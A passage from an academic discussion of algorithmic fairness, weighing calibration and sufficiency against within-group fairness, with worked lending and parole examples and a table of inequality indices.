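This objection applies to decisions too, since a 20-year-old woman cannot infer what her acceptance means from equal PPVs for men and women. It also affects within-group fairness, because two applicants may swap ranks once the bank learns more about them. But the passed-over applicant can still complain that the bank believed her chance of repaying was 0.9 and lent to someone it believed to be a much worse risk, even if 0.9 is not her one true chance.

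In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that calibration is necessary for fairness. He argues that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, reach a mixed answer by asking who ends up worse off. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination. In their two examples, a practice counts as this only if it leaves one group worse off than another. In the first example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender that scores how likely they are to enjoy each film. Watching a film they enjoy is worth 1 to them, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so they should watch whenever the chance of enjoying it is above 50%. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, Bob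 watches films he should have skipped and skips others he should have watched. Men are then worse off than women, so the lack of calibration is unfair.

Loi and Heitz's second example is a judge who uses calibrated scores to decide on parole, with different cut-offs for men and women. The only harm they count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If the judge keeps the same share of such people in prison in each group, neither group is worse off by this measure. The predictive values of the judge's decisions generally still differ between men and women, so fairness in this case does not require sufficiency.

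The result depends on how one measures harm, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge. Suppose 60% of male prisoners and 80% of female prisoners would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly holds 20% of these people in each group. This harms 12% of all the men and 16% of all the women. To harm an equal share of all the men and all the women, the judge would need different error rates for each group. Neither way of measuring harm requires equal predictive values, but neither protects individuals within a group. A judge could satisfy either standard by drawing lots, while holding many low-risk prisoners and releasing riskier ones of the same sex.

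In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), Binns questions whether the two really conflict, arguing that the same egalitarian principles can support both. In his view, they clash when people apply statistical measures without asking where the unfairness in a particular case comes from.

In Low, the two measures conflict because of arithmetic, so examining the principles more closely will not remove the conflict. But Binns's argument helps to decide which measure should give way. If the bank wants equal predictive values because it should judge people on the evidence and not by their group, the same reason counts against choosing someone at 0.1 over someone at 0.9. Turning down good applicants in Low also does nothing to solve the problem, because it originates in Middle.

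### Other meanings of within-group fairness

Some researchers use "within-group fairness" for other ideas, which do not all conflict with sufficiency in the same way. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues measure how unequally a rule benefits people. A correct decision gives a person a benefit of 1, an undeserved acceptance gives 2 and an undeserved refusal gives 0. If b is a person's benefit and m is the average benefit, the version of the index they use in their experiments is

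inequality = ½ × (average of (b/m)² − 1).

One of their examples has ten people in three groups and a total inequality of 0.2. If everyone received their group's average benefit, the index would be 0.025, which is the inequality between groups. The remaining 0.175 is the inequality within groups.

By this index, even a plain cut-off is unfair within a group if its mistakes leave some people better off than others. The table shows the index for the 3,000 applicants in Low.

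| Rule in Low | Loans | Inversions | Inequality within Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 750 | No | 0.054 |
| Fewer loans, all to people at 0.9 | 250 | No | 0.152 |
| Best rule under sufficiency | 250 | Yes | 0.174 |

Sufficiency more than triples the index, but most of the increase comes from making fewer loans, and only 0.022 of it comes from the inversions. This measure therefore includes the non-comparative complaint that the narrower definition of within-group fairness leaves out.

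Speicher and colleagues also prove a trade-off among rules that meet the same accuracy requirement. If the rule with the least total inequality does not also have the least inequality between groups, then minimising only the inequality between groups must increase the inequality within them. Unlike the trade-off that forces inversions, this one can occur even when nobody loses out to a lower scorer.

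Kim and colleagues compare a model's decisions with those it would have made without a fairness requirement. They find unfairness within a group only if the requirement turns some acceptances into refusals and some refusals into acceptances. They measure it as the smaller of these two shares of the group. In Low, 550 people lose a loan they would have had with the cut-off at 0.5, and 50 gain one. In High, 50 lose a loan and 550 gain one. The measure is therefore 50 in 3,000, or 1.7%, in both groups.

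If the original rule is a cut-off, every such exchange creates an inversion, but a bank can also create inversions without an exchange. For example, it can satisfy sufficiency in A and B, with a PPV of 0.788 and a FOR of 0.362, by making fewer loans than it would with the shared cut-off. In A, it drops 340 of the 400 loans to people at 0.6. In B, it drops 76 of the 800 loans at random, including about 48 to people at 0.9, while about 270 people at 0.6 keep theirs. This creates inversions in B but passes Kim and colleagues' test, because nobody gains a loan. The rule is also almost as accurate as the best sufficient rule.

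So sufficiency does not always conflict with this kind of within-group fairness, although it does in Low and High. Kim and colleagues report that their algorithms improve within-group fairness without sacrificing accuracy or fairness between groups. But the requirements they study, such as equal selection rates, do not include sufficiency.

### What the forced inversions count against

The inversions are a strong reason to reject sufficiency as a fixed requirement for yes-or-no decisions. Refusing the 550 people at 0.9 in Low does not benefit anyone in Middle, because the bank could make the same decisions in Middle while using a plain cut-off in Low and High. Sufficiency can also hurt a group that a fairness requirement should protect. In the credit data, it halves the share of black people who get credit.

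Baumann questions fairness constraints that make some subgroups significantly worse off. In an earlier paper, he, Hannák and Heitz more cautiously ask policymakers to consider such side effects before imposing a criterion. The case against sufficiency depends on these side effects. It is much weaker where the groups' boundaries cross at a point with little loss of accuracy, because the bank can then satisfy sufficiency without inversions. The bank still has reason to measure predictive values, since a large gap can reveal a group, such as Middle, whose members its model barely distinguishes from one another.

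Accepting inversions to achieve sufficiency is easiest to defend when other people rely on the decisions, the decision maker cannot disclose the scores, and few applicants lose out. Inversions can be close to absent, as in the version of the COMPAS analysis where the best sufficient rule is almost a plain cut-off. In Low, where the bank turns away almost three quarters of its best applicants, it is hard to see what benefit to landlords or investors could justify them.

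The inversions also give some reason to distrust yes-or-no decisions, because the scores mean the same in every group until the bank divides them into two classes. Loi and Heitz point out that the users of a film recommender have different alternatives. For someone whose alternative is a book worth 0.5, a film is worth watching only if the chance of enjoying it is above 75%. A film with a score of 0.6 suits a viewer with nothing better to do but not the one with the book. Both can choose well if they see a calibrated score, but a simple recommendation to watch or skip the film would mislead one of them.

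A judge who is given a score instead of a recommendation must still choose a cut-off, because each prisoner is either released or held. If the judge also wants equal predictive values for several groups, they will usually have to hold some prisoners while releasing riskier ones from the same group.
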